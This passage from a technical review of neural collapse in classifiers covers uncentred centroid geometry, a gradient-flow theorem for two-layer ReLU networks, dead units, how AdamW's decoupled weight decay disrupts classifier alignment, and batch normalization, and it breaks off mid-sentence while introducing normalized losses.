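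Tirer and Bruna summarise the whole arrangement in a single number. They take the matrix of dot products between uncentred centroids, divide it by its norm, and measure its distance from I/√K, the corresponding matrix for centroids of equal length at right angles. This distance is 0 for the axes configuration. For the best origin configuration with equal margins, it is 0.77 with two classes, 0.65 with three and 0.58 with ten. Other departures from right angles also raise it, so identifying the cause still requires the individual centroid lengths.

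With three or more classes, the best origin configuration changes the centred measurements, but they do not show that a centroid is at the origin. For three classes, the centred centroids have cosines of −0.40, −0.40 and −0.68 instead of −0.5, which could be mistaken for incomplete collapse. The earlier example with centroids (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) scores perfectly on these measurements. For a given margin m, an arrangement of this shape has a penalty of 2.83m, compared with 2.73m for the best origin configuration.

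When a class is stuck at the origin, the inputs to the ReLU show whether it can leave. If any unit has a positive input for that class, gradient can still pass through the unit. If all the inputs are negative, only changes driven by other classes or by weight decay can make a unit active again.

### Evidence from trained networks

Non-exhaustive searches of papers and forum posts found no report of a trained network that ended in the origin configuration, and no data on how often this happens for different numbers of classes. The derivations show that the configuration can exist and persist, but not how often the starting weights lead to it.

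Most published measurements of neural collapse could have missed a centroid at the origin, at least with two classes, because they centre the centroids first. The counts of dead units by Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto do not show whether one occurred either. On CIFAR-10, an average of 24% of the units were dead per class, which would be possible even if one class had no active units and the other nine had 16% dead units each.

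The few studies that examined uncentred centroids, including those by Dang and colleagues and by Tirer and Bruna, found them nearly at right angles to each other, with no class at the origin. Neither of these two studies surveyed many random starts with two or three classes and a narrow last hidden layer, where a class is most likely to have no active units.

The convergence theorem in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* gives conditions, including conditions on the starting weights, under which every class in a two-layer network keeps a nonzero centroid. The features of each class line up along one direction but may differ in length, because such a small network cannot always map them to a single point.

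## Two-layer ReLU networks: how the starting weights decide

In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal follow each unit of a ReLU network with one hidden layer throughout training. They prove that gradient flow brings the class centroids to right angles with one another if the classes are well separated and each class starts with at least one usable unit. If a class has no usable unit, its centroid can end at the origin.

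### The network, the data and the start

The network has N hidden units and no biases. Unit j has a vector of incoming weights aⱼ and gives the output max(0, aⱼ·x) on input x. These N outputs form the feature of x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a single output is enough, equal to the difference between the two logits:

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, aⱼ·x).

Here vⱼ is the outgoing weight of unit j. The margin of example i is yᵢf(xᵢ).

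Min and colleagues assume that any two inputs from the same class have a positive dot product and any two from different classes have a negative one. This condition, orthogonal separability, is much stronger than linear separability. Raw images cannot satisfy it, because their pixel values are non-negative, which makes the dot products between them non-negative too. Subtracting the average image from every image makes negative dot products possible.

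A small dataset that meets the condition has the positive inputs (3, 1) and (2, 1) and the negative inputs (−3, 1) and (−2, 1). The dot product is 7 within each class and between −8 and −3 across classes. Adding biases to the hidden units would be like adding an input coordinate fixed at 1. This would increase every dot product by 1, and the condition would still hold.

The theorem also requires a small and balanced start. "Small" means that all starting weights contain a common factor ε close to zero, and "balanced" means that ‖aⱼ‖ = |vⱼ| for every unit. Under gradient flow, the weights then change according to

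aⱼ′ = vⱼ Σ gᵢyᵢxᵢ and vⱼ′ = Σ gᵢyᵢ(aⱼ·xᵢ),

where both sums run over the examples that activate unit j. The number gᵢ is the rate at which the loss of example i falls as its margin grows, and it is always positive.

These equations keep ‖aⱼ‖² − vⱼ² constant, so a balanced unit stays balanced. Its outgoing weight could change sign only if the whole unit first shrank to zero, which would take infinitely long. The outgoing weight therefore keeps its initial sign, and we call the unit positive or negative according to that sign.

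### Early phase: units turn toward a class or die

The data condition determines how each unit's response to each input changes. For a positive input x, the equation for aⱼ gives

(aⱼ·x)′ = vⱼ Σ gᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x).

Every term in the sum is positive because yᵢ and xᵢ·x are both positive when xᵢ belongs to the positive class and both negative when it belongs to the negative class. So for a positive unit, aⱼ·x never decreases on positive inputs, and by the same reasoning it never increases on negative inputs. For a negative unit, the directions are reversed.

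The table follows four positive units on the small dataset. The actual starting weights are these vectors times a small factor.

| Incoming weights | aⱼ·x on the positive inputs | aⱼ·x on the negative inputs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4, 3 | −2, −1 | serves the positive class from the start |
| (−1, 1) | −2, −1 | 4, 3 | turns and then serves the positive class |
| (−2, −1) | −7, −5 | 5, 3 | dies |
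| (0, −1) | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | dead from the start |

The unit that starts at (−1, 1) responds at first only to negative inputs, which push it in the direction (5, −2). It begins to respond to the positive input (2, 1) while both negative inputs still activate it, and that response cannot fall afterward. The unit that starts at (−2, −1) is pushed in the same direction, but it stops responding to all negative inputs before it responds to any positive one, and then it receives no gradient.

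While the weights are small, all outputs are close to zero and the gᵢ are nearly equal. The surviving positive units therefore turn toward the mean direction of the positive inputs, and the surviving negative units turn toward that of the negative inputs. According to Min and colleagues, the weights stay at most of order √ε for a time proportional to ln(1/ε), which is long enough for the units to turn.

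After this phase, positive inputs activate only positive units and negative inputs activate only negative units. Features of different classes share no active units, so they are orthogonal.

The theorem's live-unit condition requires that, for each class, at least one unit with the matching sign responds to at least one example of that class at the start. That response cannot fall, so the unit stays active and neither class is left without one. The condition also excludes units that point exactly along the mean direction of the opposite class, because they could take arbitrarily long to turn away. A random start produces such a unit with probability zero. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2023) gives explicit bounds on how long the phase lasts.

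### Late phase: one line per class

Once the classes use separate units, the loss splits into two independent parts. All remaining positive units are active on all positive inputs, so ReLU no longer affects them and they form a linear network. With r = Σ gᵢxᵢ, summed over the positive class, each of these units follows

aⱼ′ = vⱼr and vⱼ′ = aⱼ·r.

The vector r is the same for every unit, so as the weights grow without limit, their starting differences become negligible and all the aⱼ line up in one direction. The examples with the smallest margins have the largest gᵢ and dominate r. The common direction therefore approaches the unit vector u that maximizes the smallest dot product u·xᵢ in the class.

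When all the incoming weights are parallel to u, unit j outputs ‖aⱼ‖(u·x) on input x. The ratios between the units' outputs are then the same for every input of the class, so the features lie on one line through the origin. Their positions on the line still depend on u·x.

In the small dataset, u points along (2, 1) for the positive class. The feature of (3, 1) is 1.4 times as long as that of (2, 1), and the ratio is the same in the negative class. NC1 settles at 0.014 however long training continues. A network can therefore have a low NC1 value without its classes contracting to points.

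The theorem states that the direction of the whole weight vector converges, and that in the limit:

- the features of each class lie on one line through the origin,
- the lines of different classes are at right angles and use separate units,
- the outgoing weights follow these lines, with the sign of the class if there are two classes and in the pattern of a simplex if there are more.

The result holds without weight decay and with as few as one unit per class. It gives the axes configuration, except that the lengths can differ. Let γ be the smallest value of u·x in a class. At the end of training, the hardest example of every class has the same margin, but the length of its feature is proportional to √γ. If one class has four times the γ of another, its hardest example has a feature twice as long. The centred centroids then do not form a perfect simplex, although the uncentred ones are exactly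 at right angles.

### More than two classes

With K classes, a unit's outgoing weights form a vector with one entry per logit, and this vector can rotate. In the early phase, if a unit comes to serve class k, its incoming weights turn toward the mean input of that class. Its outgoing weights turn toward column k of the simplex matrix M, which has a positive entry for class k and equal negative entries for the other classes.

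A unit may initially respond to several classes, and it is hard to predict which one it will end up serving. Min and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring every unit to start close to one class. If a unit belongs to class k, then:

- the squared number of class-k examples that activate it must exceed the sum of the squared numbers for the other classes,
- its total response to class k must be more than twice its total response to all other classes,
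- the cosine between its outgoing weights and column k of M must be at least 1 − 1/(2(K−1)).

Random starts rarely satisfy these requirements. With three classes, the required cosine is 0.75. A random direction in three dimensions has at least this cosine with a given column 12.5% of the time, so each unit has at most a 37.5% chance of qualifying. The chance that all units in a 50-unit layer qualify is below 10⁻²¹. Min and colleagues suggest starting each unit from a randomly chosen training example, with the matching column of M as its outgoing weights. Every unit then meets the conditions, and with three classes and ten units, a given class has a 1.7% chance of getting no unit.

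The data must also meet a stricter condition. Let s be the smallest cosine between inputs of the same class, and let −c be the largest cosine between inputs of different classes. If all inputs have the same length, the theorem requires

1/(cs²) < 2K − 3.

Rankin's bound limits c to at most 1/(K−1). With three classes, s must therefore be above 0.82, so any two inputs of the same class must lie within about 35° of each other. Min and colleagues believe the extra data condition comes from their method of proof and is not needed in practice. Their late-phase analysis applies whenever the classes have separate units at some point in training, however that happened.

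### Tests on handwritten digits and ResNets

Min and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units on the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2, after subtracting the average image. They drew the starting weights from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 0.001 and ran SGD for 50 epochs, with batches of 1,000 images and a step size of 0.1. The images satisfied the data condition only approximately, and the starting weights were not balanced and were unlikely to meet the three requirements above.

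The trained network still had the predicted structure. Three directions reproduced its features with a relative error of about 0.2%, but reproduced the original images with an error of about 61%. Three directions should be enough if each class lies on its own line, and a plot of the features showed three such lines.

In a second experiment, Min and colleagues replaced the final layer of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with a two-layer ReLU classifier of width 1,000. They trained each network five times on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. Features collapsed more strongly when a normalization layer first rescaled each input to the classifier to a fixed size. This fits the theorem, in which the remaining spread within a class comes from differences in u·x.

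### How width changes the odds

In a network with a single output and random starting weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, a given unit has the right sign for the positive class with probability 1/2 and responds to a given input from that class with probability 1/2. It does both with probability 1/4, so the probability that the class starts with no live unit among N independent units is 0.75ᴺ. The risk is lower if the class has several inputs pointing in different directions, because a unit needs to respond to only one of them.

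Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018) proved in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* that a layer of N ReLU units with random symmetric weights outputs zero on a fixed nonzero input with probability 0.5ᴺ. This is smaller than 0.75ᴺ because it covers only the case where no unit responds, whereas 0.75ᴺ also covers cases where some units respond but none with the right sign for the class.

| Width N | No unit responds to a given input | No unit serves a given class | At least one of two classes has no unit |
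|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 56% | 88% |
| 4 | 6% | 32% | 57% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 11% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

For a layer with 512 units, 0.75ᴺ is about 10⁻⁶⁴, so bad luck of this kind matters only in narrow layers.

The last two columns somewhat overstate the risk because they count the unit at (−1, 1) in the earlier table as lost, although it turns and serves the positive class. With Gaussian weights, one input per class and a cosine of −c between the two inputs, the equations for the early phase give a probability of

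1/4 + arcsin(c)/(4π)

that a unit ends up serving a given class, for any c between 0 and 1. At c = 0.5 this is 29%, and the chance that no unit serves the class is 25% at width 4 and 3% at width 10.

A unit that is active on a class but has outgoing weights that count against it might also join that class if those weights change sign. Suppose only one input of length 1, from class k, activates the unit. Let p be the unit's response to it and q the component of the outgoing weights that favours class k. Early in training, p changes at a rate proportional to q, and q at a rate proportional to p, with the same constant, so p² − q² stays fixed. Suppose q starts out negative. If p > |q|, q becomes positive and the unit joins class k, but if p < |q|, p reaches zero first and the unit dies.

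Recruitment is impossible with a single output and a balanced start, because |q| then equals the length of the incoming weights, which p cannot exceed. With three or more classes, only part of the outgoing vector favours or opposes class k, so |q| can be smaller than p. Recruitment should still be rare for high-dimensional inputs, because p is usually small. For a random unit and a 784-pixel image, it is typically about 4% of the length of the incoming weights.

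As the previous section showed, a network with a final bias can classify the positive class correctly even if no unit serves that class and its centroid is at the origin. But the bias does not change the signs in the equation for aⱼ·x, so it cannot make any unit start serving the class.

A deeper network has more layers that can fail. Lu and colleagues proved that, with zero starting biases, the chance of a zero output on a fixed input is one minus the product of (1 − 0.5ᴺ) over the ReLU layers, where N is the number of units in each layer. For ten layers of ten units, this is about 1%. For ten layers of three units, they put the risk that the whole network starts out constant at more than 60%.

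In their experiments, ten-layer networks with two units per layer were trained to fit the function |x|, which a single hidden layer of two units can represent exactly. About 90% of runs ended with a constant output, with each of several common starting distributions and optimizers. In most of these runs, the hidden layers contributed nothing and the final bias equalled the average target. A few runs fitted part of the input range and gave a constant on the rest. These were regression problems, but the partial failures resemble a classifier in which one class has no active units and only the bias identifies it.

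### Networks that cannot collapse to points

Even if every class has its own units, a shallow network may be unable to map a whole class to one point. Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, worked out when a ReLU network can reproduce the optimum of the unconstrained features model with non-negative features. For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, each class needs a weight vector β such that

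- β·x = 1 for every training input x of the class,
- β·x ≤ 0 for every training input of the other classes.

A unit with these incoming weights gives the same output for every example in the class and zero for all others. These conditions do not depend on width, so adding units repeats the same problem without making it easier to solve.

The small dataset fails this test. The only β that gives 1 on both (3, 1) and (2, 1) is (0, 1), which also gives 1 on the negative inputs. The features of the two classes can therefore converge to separate lines, as the theorem of Min and colleagues predicts, but they cannot collapse to separate points.

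With n examples per class and d input dimensions, the first condition is a system of n equations in d unknowns. If d < n, it normally has no solution. MNIST has 784 pixels and about 6,000 training images per digit, so a two-layer network without biases cannot collapse its classes exactly, however wide it is. A solution always exists if all Kn training inputs are linearly independent, which requires d ≥ Kn.

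Between these limits, the result depends on how tightly each class clusters. Hong and Ling modelled each class as a centre plus Gaussian noise. A solution exists with high probability if the noise is small enough compared with the distances between the centres. For large n, a solution also exists at any noise level if d is somewhat greater than (K+1)n/2.

A second hidden layer removes most of these restrictions. If the first hidden layer is random and wide enough, its outputs on the training inputs are linearly independent even if the inputs are not. Hong and Ling proved that the required width grows roughly like Kn·ln(Kn), where Kn is the number of examples, times a factor that depends on the data. The only requirement on the inputs, which are scaled to length 1, is that no two are parallel.

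E and Wojtowytsch found a similar failure in an example where the inputs are single numbers, with one class between −2 and −1 and the other between 1 and 2. Very wide two-layer ReLU networks can give a constant output on each class, but under some technical assumptions, gradient flow approaches a classifier with the largest margin for its weight norm. For every such classifier, the output at x = 2 is between 1.5 and 2 times the output at x = 1. These classifiers have the structure that Min and colleagues describe, with separate units for each class and features spread along a line.

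E and Wojtowytsch's example of three inputs on a line, mentioned earlier, has −1 and 1 in one class and 0 in the other. The network has three units with an activation that is flat, at 0 for values below zero and at 1 for values above one. They chose the starting weights so that every training input falls on a flat part, which means the incoming weights receive no gradient and the features never change. The features of −1 and 1 remain (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which are at right angles even though both inputs belong to the same class.

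The outgoing weights can still learn to separate the classes. If the two outer inputs count equally in the loss, the difference between their outputs approaches ln 2, about 0.69. The outputs grow without limit, so this difference becomes small relative to them, but the features do not move closer together. This example has no ReLU units, so it mainly shows that the starting weights can keep features from merging even when the loss goes to zero.

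### Poor solutions on easy data

The minima of Laurent and von Brecht, in which some examples activate no unit, exist for any linearly separable data, including orthogonally separable data, so the theorem of Min and colleagues does not imply that the loss surface is free of traps. In the small dataset, if every positive unit starts at (0, −1), the network does not respond to the positive class from the start, but gradient flow separates the classes if one of those units starts at (1, 1) instead.

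Laurent and von Brecht explain why such traps are hard to leave. They divide the space of weights into cells. Within a cell, no unit switches on or off for any example, and no example starts or stops contributing to the hinge loss. The loss there is linear in each layer's weights when the other layers are fixed, so a local minimum must lie either in a region where the loss is constant or on a boundary between cells. Without a final bias, a network is in a constant region if its hidden units are all off for some examples and its margin is above 1 on all others. The gradient is then zero for each example separately, so training on random batches can't move the network out.

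Small starting weights can also make training fail when the data are less favourable. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword*, constructed three training points that a network with two units can fit. If the starting weights are small enough, all the positive units turn to point in the same direction early in training and from then on behave almost like a single unit. Training then stops at a point that does not fit the data. How small the weights must be for this to happen depends only on the data, so adding units does not prevent it.

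### From gradient flow to SGD

The full theorem of Min and colleagues covers only gradient flow, but more is known about the late phase under ordinary gradient descent. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks in which multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, such as two-layer ReLU networks without biases. Once the loss falls below a threshold, a smoothed version of the margin, measured relative to the size of the weights, increases over time. The weight direction then approaches points that satisfy the KKT conditions for the largest margin, as in the theorem of Ji and colleagues for free features.

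This result does not apply when a class activates no unit in a network without biases, because the loss then never falls below the threshold. Adding a final bias lets the loss fall below it, but the network then lacks the scaling property the result requires. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) mentions extensions of margin results to networks with biases, and results for linear classifiers in which SGD with a fixed step size behaves much like gradient descent. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks* (2024) proves that the relative margin also converges under gradient descent with large fixed steps, once the loss is low enough. Gradient descent here uses the whole training set at each step, so there is no sampling noise.

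For two orthogonally separable classes, part of the early-phase argument also holds for plain SGD, without momentum or weight decay. Each update to a unit is still a sum of terms yᵢxᵢ with coefficients of the same sign, whatever the batch and step size. If a positive unit responds to at least one positive input and to no negative input, no update can lower its outgoing weight or its responses to the positive class, so no step can make it inactive on every input.

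The opposite outcome is also permanent. If all positive units are dead and no negative unit responds to a positive input, updates can only lower the responses to the positive class, and sampling noise cannot restore them. Large steps can change the outcome only before training reaches one of these two states. A large step can flip the sign of an outgoing weight, which gradient flow cannot do, and this can give a class a unit it lacked or remove its only one.

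Real images don't satisfy the data condition, so updates from one class can switch off units that serve another. It is not known how often this leaves a class with no unit. Min and colleagues' SGD experiment on three digits ended in the predicted arrangement, but the network had 50 units, so a class was very unlikely to start without one.

Hong and Ling tested SGD on two Gaussian classes with 300 examples each, using penalties on the features and the final layer. With tight clusters, the NC1 measure fell below 10⁻⁴ in nearly all settings after 100,000 epochs. When the noise was at least about as large as the class centres, NC1 stopped falling much earlier, even when the input dimension was high enough to guarantee that a fully collapsed optimum exists. Hong and Ling suggest that training was either very slow or stuck in local minima, but it is unclear from their measurements which of these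 happened.

In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) provide evidence that slow training can look like dead units. They trained VGG and ResNet models on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images and recorded how often the ReLU units fired. By the end of training, units in layers without shortcut connections generally fired less than 50% of the time on average, and in one VGG-16 layer the average was 20%. Layers whose units fired less often also tended to settle more slowly.

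Their model of a single unit explains why. A unit learns only from inputs that activate it, so in most directions its error is multiplied by about 1 − ηP at each step, where η is the step size and P is the share of inputs that activate the unit. A unit activated by 5% of inputs therefore needs about ten times as many steps as one activated by half of them. Douglas and Yu averaged over all classes, so their figures do not show whether any class activated no units.

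## SGD against Adam: optimizer, weight decay and normalization

Gradient flow and plain SGD move every weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam first rescales each coordinate of the gradient, which changes the effect of weight decay. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* introduced AdamW, which applies the decay after the rescaling instead of before it. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* attributes a difference in the final geometry to this change.

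### One step of weight decay, written both ways

Let θ be a single weight, g the gradient of the training loss with respect to it, η the step size and λ the decay rate. Adam keeps running averages of g and g², and steps by the first average divided by the square root of the second. If both averages cover only the current batch, this ratio is the sign of the gradient, +1 or −1. Coupled decay adds λθ to the gradient before taking the sign, and decoupled decay adds it afterwards:

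coupled: new θ = θ − η · sign(g + λθ)

decoupled: new θ = θ − η · (sign(g) + λθ)

Suppose a weight θ = 3 has loss gradient g = −0.001, with weight decay coefficient λ = 0.0005 and learning rate η = 0.01. The loss pulls the weight up with a force of 0.001, and the penalty pulls it down with a force of λθ = 0.0015.

| Method | Coupled decay | Decoupled decay |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2.999995 | 2.999995 |
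| Sign descent | 2.99 | 3.009985 |

When the update uses only the sign of the gradient, coupled decay shrinks the weight, which lowers the penalized loss. Decoupled decay would let the weight grow until λθ reached 1, at θ = 2,000. Coupled sign descent can settle only where g = −λθ, where the gradient of the penalized loss is zero. Zhu and colleagues' theorem describes the minima of that loss, so it does not apply to AdamW, which uses decoupled decay.

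### The optimizer experiments

The experiments comprise 3,888 training runs of 200 epochs each, with two networks (ResNet9 and VGG9), three datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and six optimizers. Three of the optimizers are SGD, Adam and Signum, and the other three are their versions with decoupled weight decay, SGDW, AdamW and SignumW. Signum steps by the sign of an averaged gradient. The runs cover every combination of three step sizes, six momentum values and six decay rates for each optimizer, network and dataset. The analysis includes the roughly 2,500 runs that reached 99% training accuracy.

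Besides NC1 to NC3, the researchers tracked a new score, NC0. It is proportional to the length of the sum of all rows of the final weight matrix W. Centred centroids sum to zero, so rows aligned with them must also sum to zero. If NC0 does not approach zero, NC2 and NC3 cannot both hold.

The table gives final scores for ResNet9 on Fashion-MNIST, first for a recipe modelled on that of Papyan and colleagues and then for the run with the lowest NC3 score.

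| Optimizer | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, common recipe | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW, common recipe | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam, common recipe | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW, common recipe | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Signum, common recipe | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SignumW, common recipe | 3,186 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| SGD, best run | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
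| SGDW, best run | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Adam, best run | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW, best run | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

AdamW's best run had the lowest NC2 score of the four optimizers and tied for the lowest NC1. Its centroids were as close to a simplex as any other optimizer's, and the only failure was that the classifier rows did not line up with them. That run used a weight decay of 5, a hundred times the value in the other three optimizers' best runs.

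The researchers also mixed coupled and decoupled weight decay in one optimizer, with a fixed total of 0.0005, and trained ResNet9 on MNIST. As the coupled share rose, NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy hardly changed. Training for 2,000 epochs improved NC1 and NC2 for some AdamW runs but barely changed NC0 or NC3. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet showed the same contrast between Adam and AdamW. Preliminary runs with a small vision transformer were less clear. As the decay rate increased, NC0 rose and then fell with both optimizers.

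### Why the rows stop summing to zero

The coordinates of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits sum to zero, so the gradients of the rows of W also sum to zero. An SGD step on the loss therefore leaves the sum of the rows unchanged, and only weight decay changes it. Under SGDW, each step multiplies the sum by 1 − ηλ.

This formula explains why SGDW did poorly with the common recipe. Assuming a step size that starts at 0.0679 and is cut tenfold twice, and a decay rate of 0.0005, it predicts that NC0 falls by 69% in 200 epochs, which matches the measurement. With coupled decay, the decay term also accumulates in the momentum average, so a momentum of 0.9 makes the sum shrink about ten times as fast. SGDW therefore needs more decay or more time. With a decay rate of 0.05, it reached the lowest NC3 score in the table.

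Taking the signs of the gradients stops them from cancelling. With three classes in a symmetric arrangement, the gradients for one class's direction have the proportions (−2, 1, 1), which sum to zero, but their signs, (−1, 1, 1), sum to 1.

Two theorems describe how W evolves when the features are fixed at a simplex and W starts from zero. With decoupled decay, every entry of W approaches size 1/λ, positive for the correct class and negative for the others. With three classes, the row of class 1 ends up proportional to (1, −1, −1) instead of the simplex row (2, −1, −1). With coupled decay, all entries also grow at the same speed at first. But the gradients of the wrong-class entries are K − 1 times smaller, so the penalty stops those entries first, while the correct-class entry keeps growing until it is K − 1 times as large. If the step size then falls to zero on a suitable schedule, the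 rows form a simplex.

The error in the decoupled case depends on the number of classes. The cosine between each row and its centred centroid is 2√(K−1)/K:

| Classes | Row of class 1, up to scale | Angle to its centroid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0° |
| 3 | (1, −1, −1) | 19° |
| 4 | (1, −1, −1, −1) | 30° |
| 10 | (1, −1, …, −1) | 53° |

The misalignment does not affect the predictions in this example. The rows of W differ from a simplex only by a shared vector, and adding the same vector to every row leaves the probabilities unchanged. The result counts as a failure of neural collapse only if NC3 must hold for W itself. Harun and colleagues had reported collapse with AdamW at NC3 values around 0.5, which *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* counts as no collapse. Subtracting the mean row before computing NC3 would show how much of AdamW's score comes from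 the shared vector.

With two classes, the shared vector disappears under AdamW in any network. The gradients of the two rows are exact opposites on every batch, so Adam's running averages produce opposite steps, and weight decay shrinks the sum of the rows as it does under SGDW. The rows can still be misaligned with the centroids, because Adam's sign-like steps tend to equalize the weights across units even if the centroids differ more in some units than in others.

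### How cross-entropy moves the centroids

Some weight decay was necessary in practice even with SGD. Without it, the lowest scores after 2,000 epochs were about 0.2 for NC1, 0.55 for NC2 and 0.7 for NC3. With it, 200 epochs were enough to reach 0.02, 0.2 and 0.13. The solvable model of Garrod and colleagues, which has free features and no weight decay, shows why training takes so long without it.

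Their starting point, called Hadamard initialization after a family of matrices with entries +1 and −1, reduces the dynamics for four classes to three positive weights, a₁, a₂ and a₃, one for each split of the classes into two pairs. At the simplex, the weights are equal. The correct logit exceeds the three wrong ones by 2(a₁ + a₂), 2(a₁ + a₃) and 2(a₂ + a₃). In suitable units of time, gradient flow gives

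aᵢ′ = 2aᵢ · (probability of the two wrong classes on the other side of split i).

If one weight lags behind the others, the classes its split should separate are easier to confuse. The classifier assigns them more probability, so the lagging weight grows proportionally faster than the rest.

The next table shows the solution of this equation starting from the weights 0.01, 0.01 and 0.005. Two of the six pairs of centroids start too far apart and the other four too close together.

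| Time | Smallest weight / largest | Angle, two pairs | Angle, four pairs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 127° | 102° | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 122° | 104° | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 118° | 105° | 0.08 |
| 90 | 0.88 | 113° | 108° | 0.001 |
| 3,100 | 0.95 | 111° | 109° | 0.00002 |

Between times 8 and 90, when the loss is already small, the centroids still move more than half as far as they did before time 8. After that they nearly stop, because every rate of change has the probability of an error as a factor. This slowdown does not occur with squared error, where each weight follows its own S-shaped curve to a finite target.

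Progress toward the simplex is not always steady. Garrod and colleagues prove that the squared distance between the normalized weights and equality always falls for two and four classes, but can rise first with eight or more. In their example with eight classes, four of the seven weights start at 1 and three at 0.001, and after a brief dip the distance grows for the rest of the plotted run. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights falls throughout, which proves that the weights eventually converge to equality. In simulations with four classes, small random initializations behaved much like the special initialization, but the match was worse with sixteen.

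### Batch normalization puts a price on feature length

A penalty gives training a finite target, provided it limits the features as well as W. Batch normalization subtracts each unit's mean over the batch, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies by a trainable scale γ. If this is the last operation before the final layer, the average squared length of the features equals the sum of the squared scales, so weight decay on the scales directly penalizes feature length.

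Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, use this to bound how far a network can be from collapse when its loss is close to the minimum, but not at it. They penalize only W and the scales, and assume equal classes, at least three of them, and no biases. Suppose the penalized loss is within ε of its minimum. Then for at least a share 1 − δ of the classes, the average cosine between features of the same class is at least

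1 − ((K−1)/K) · √(128ρε(1−δ)/δ), where ρ = (2.718·K/λ)^(κK)

and κ is a small constant. For the same share of pairs of classes, the average cosine between their features exceeds the simplex value, −1/(K−1), by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as ε^(1/6), up to constants. The proof goes back to Lu and Steinerberger's use of Jensen's inequality. If the two sides of the inequality are nearly equal, no large group of classes can be far from the average.

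The bound is tighter for larger λ, but it is loose. A millionfold reduction in ε improves the guarantee on angles only tenfold. Because K appears in the exponent of ρ, the guarantee also weakens quickly as classes are added. With three classes, a δ just below 1/3 covers all of them. The theorem does not address whether an optimizer gets close to the minimum.

Pan and Cao trained ReLU networks of four and six layers on two artificial datasets with four classes, 16 input dimensions and 8,000 examples. They measured collapse for the worst class and the worst pair of classes as well as on average. With batch normalization, collapse became stronger as they raised weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.01. Without batch normalization, raising weight decay had an erratic effect or weakened collapse. Fixing all scales at smaller values also strengthened collapse in most settings.

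VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 mostly followed the same pattern. But on a 1,000-class version of ImageNet with small images, more weight decay brought features of different classes closer together in VGG networks, contrary to what the bound suggests. The default optimizer was Adam.

Normalization after the last ReLU also changes the origin configuration. Suppose classes 1 and 2 each activate a different unit at strength 1 and class 3 activates none. With both scales at 1, the features become (1.41, −0.71), (−0.71, 1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71). Class 3 is no longer at zero, so the final layer can classify it without a bias. Its feature is still the shortest, and its examples still send no gradient back through the ReLU. In ResNets, normalization usually comes before the ReLU, so the features stay non-negative and a class can still end at the origin.

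### A proof for whole networks

Pan and Cao's theorem assumes a low loss and covers only the last layers. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, analyze gradient descent on all layers of a deep network, but with squared error instead of cross-entropy. Their proof requires the network to end in at least two linear layers. The first layer needs at least as many units as there are training examples, or 60,000 for MNIST. The activation must be smooth with a slope that is always positive, which rules out dead units.

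Training then has two phases. In the first, the training error falls exponentially. In the second, which lasts far longer, for a time proportional to 1/λ, weight decay balances the linear layers, meaning that for neighbouring layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ shrinks toward zero.

Balance leads to NC1 because the network's outputs nearly equal the labels, so they are almost the same for all examples of a class. Any remaining spread in the features must lie in directions that the last layer maps to zero, and in balanced layers the previous layer produces almost nothing in those directions. The theorem requires a small penalty, small steps and long training.

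For the centroids to be at right angles, the linear layers must also stretch all relevant directions about equally. Jacot and colleagues prove a bound, under some further conditions, on how uneven this stretching can be at any global minimum. They also show that balance divides the unevenness among the layers. If the linear layers together stretch one direction 100 times as much as another, the ratio in each layer is 10 with two layers and 2.2 with six. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the centroids came closer to right angles as linear layers were added, while NC1 hardly depended on the number of layers.

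### Are free feature lengths to blame?

Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Collapse by Design* that ordinary cross-entropy does not reach collapse in practice because the lengths of features and classifier rows are free. Training can then lower the loss without improving any angle, by enlarging the logits or, if only the classifier matrix W is penalized, by enlarging the features.

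Their remedy is to divide every feature and every row by its length and to drop the bias. Let uᵢ be the normalized feature of example i, vₖ the normalized row of class k, and y the correct class of example i. An older loss of this kind, NormFace, is cross-entropy with the logits vₖ·uᵢ/τ, where the constant τ sets their scale. Koromilas and colleagues propose two variants, which compare each row with the examples in the batch instead of comparing each example with the rows:

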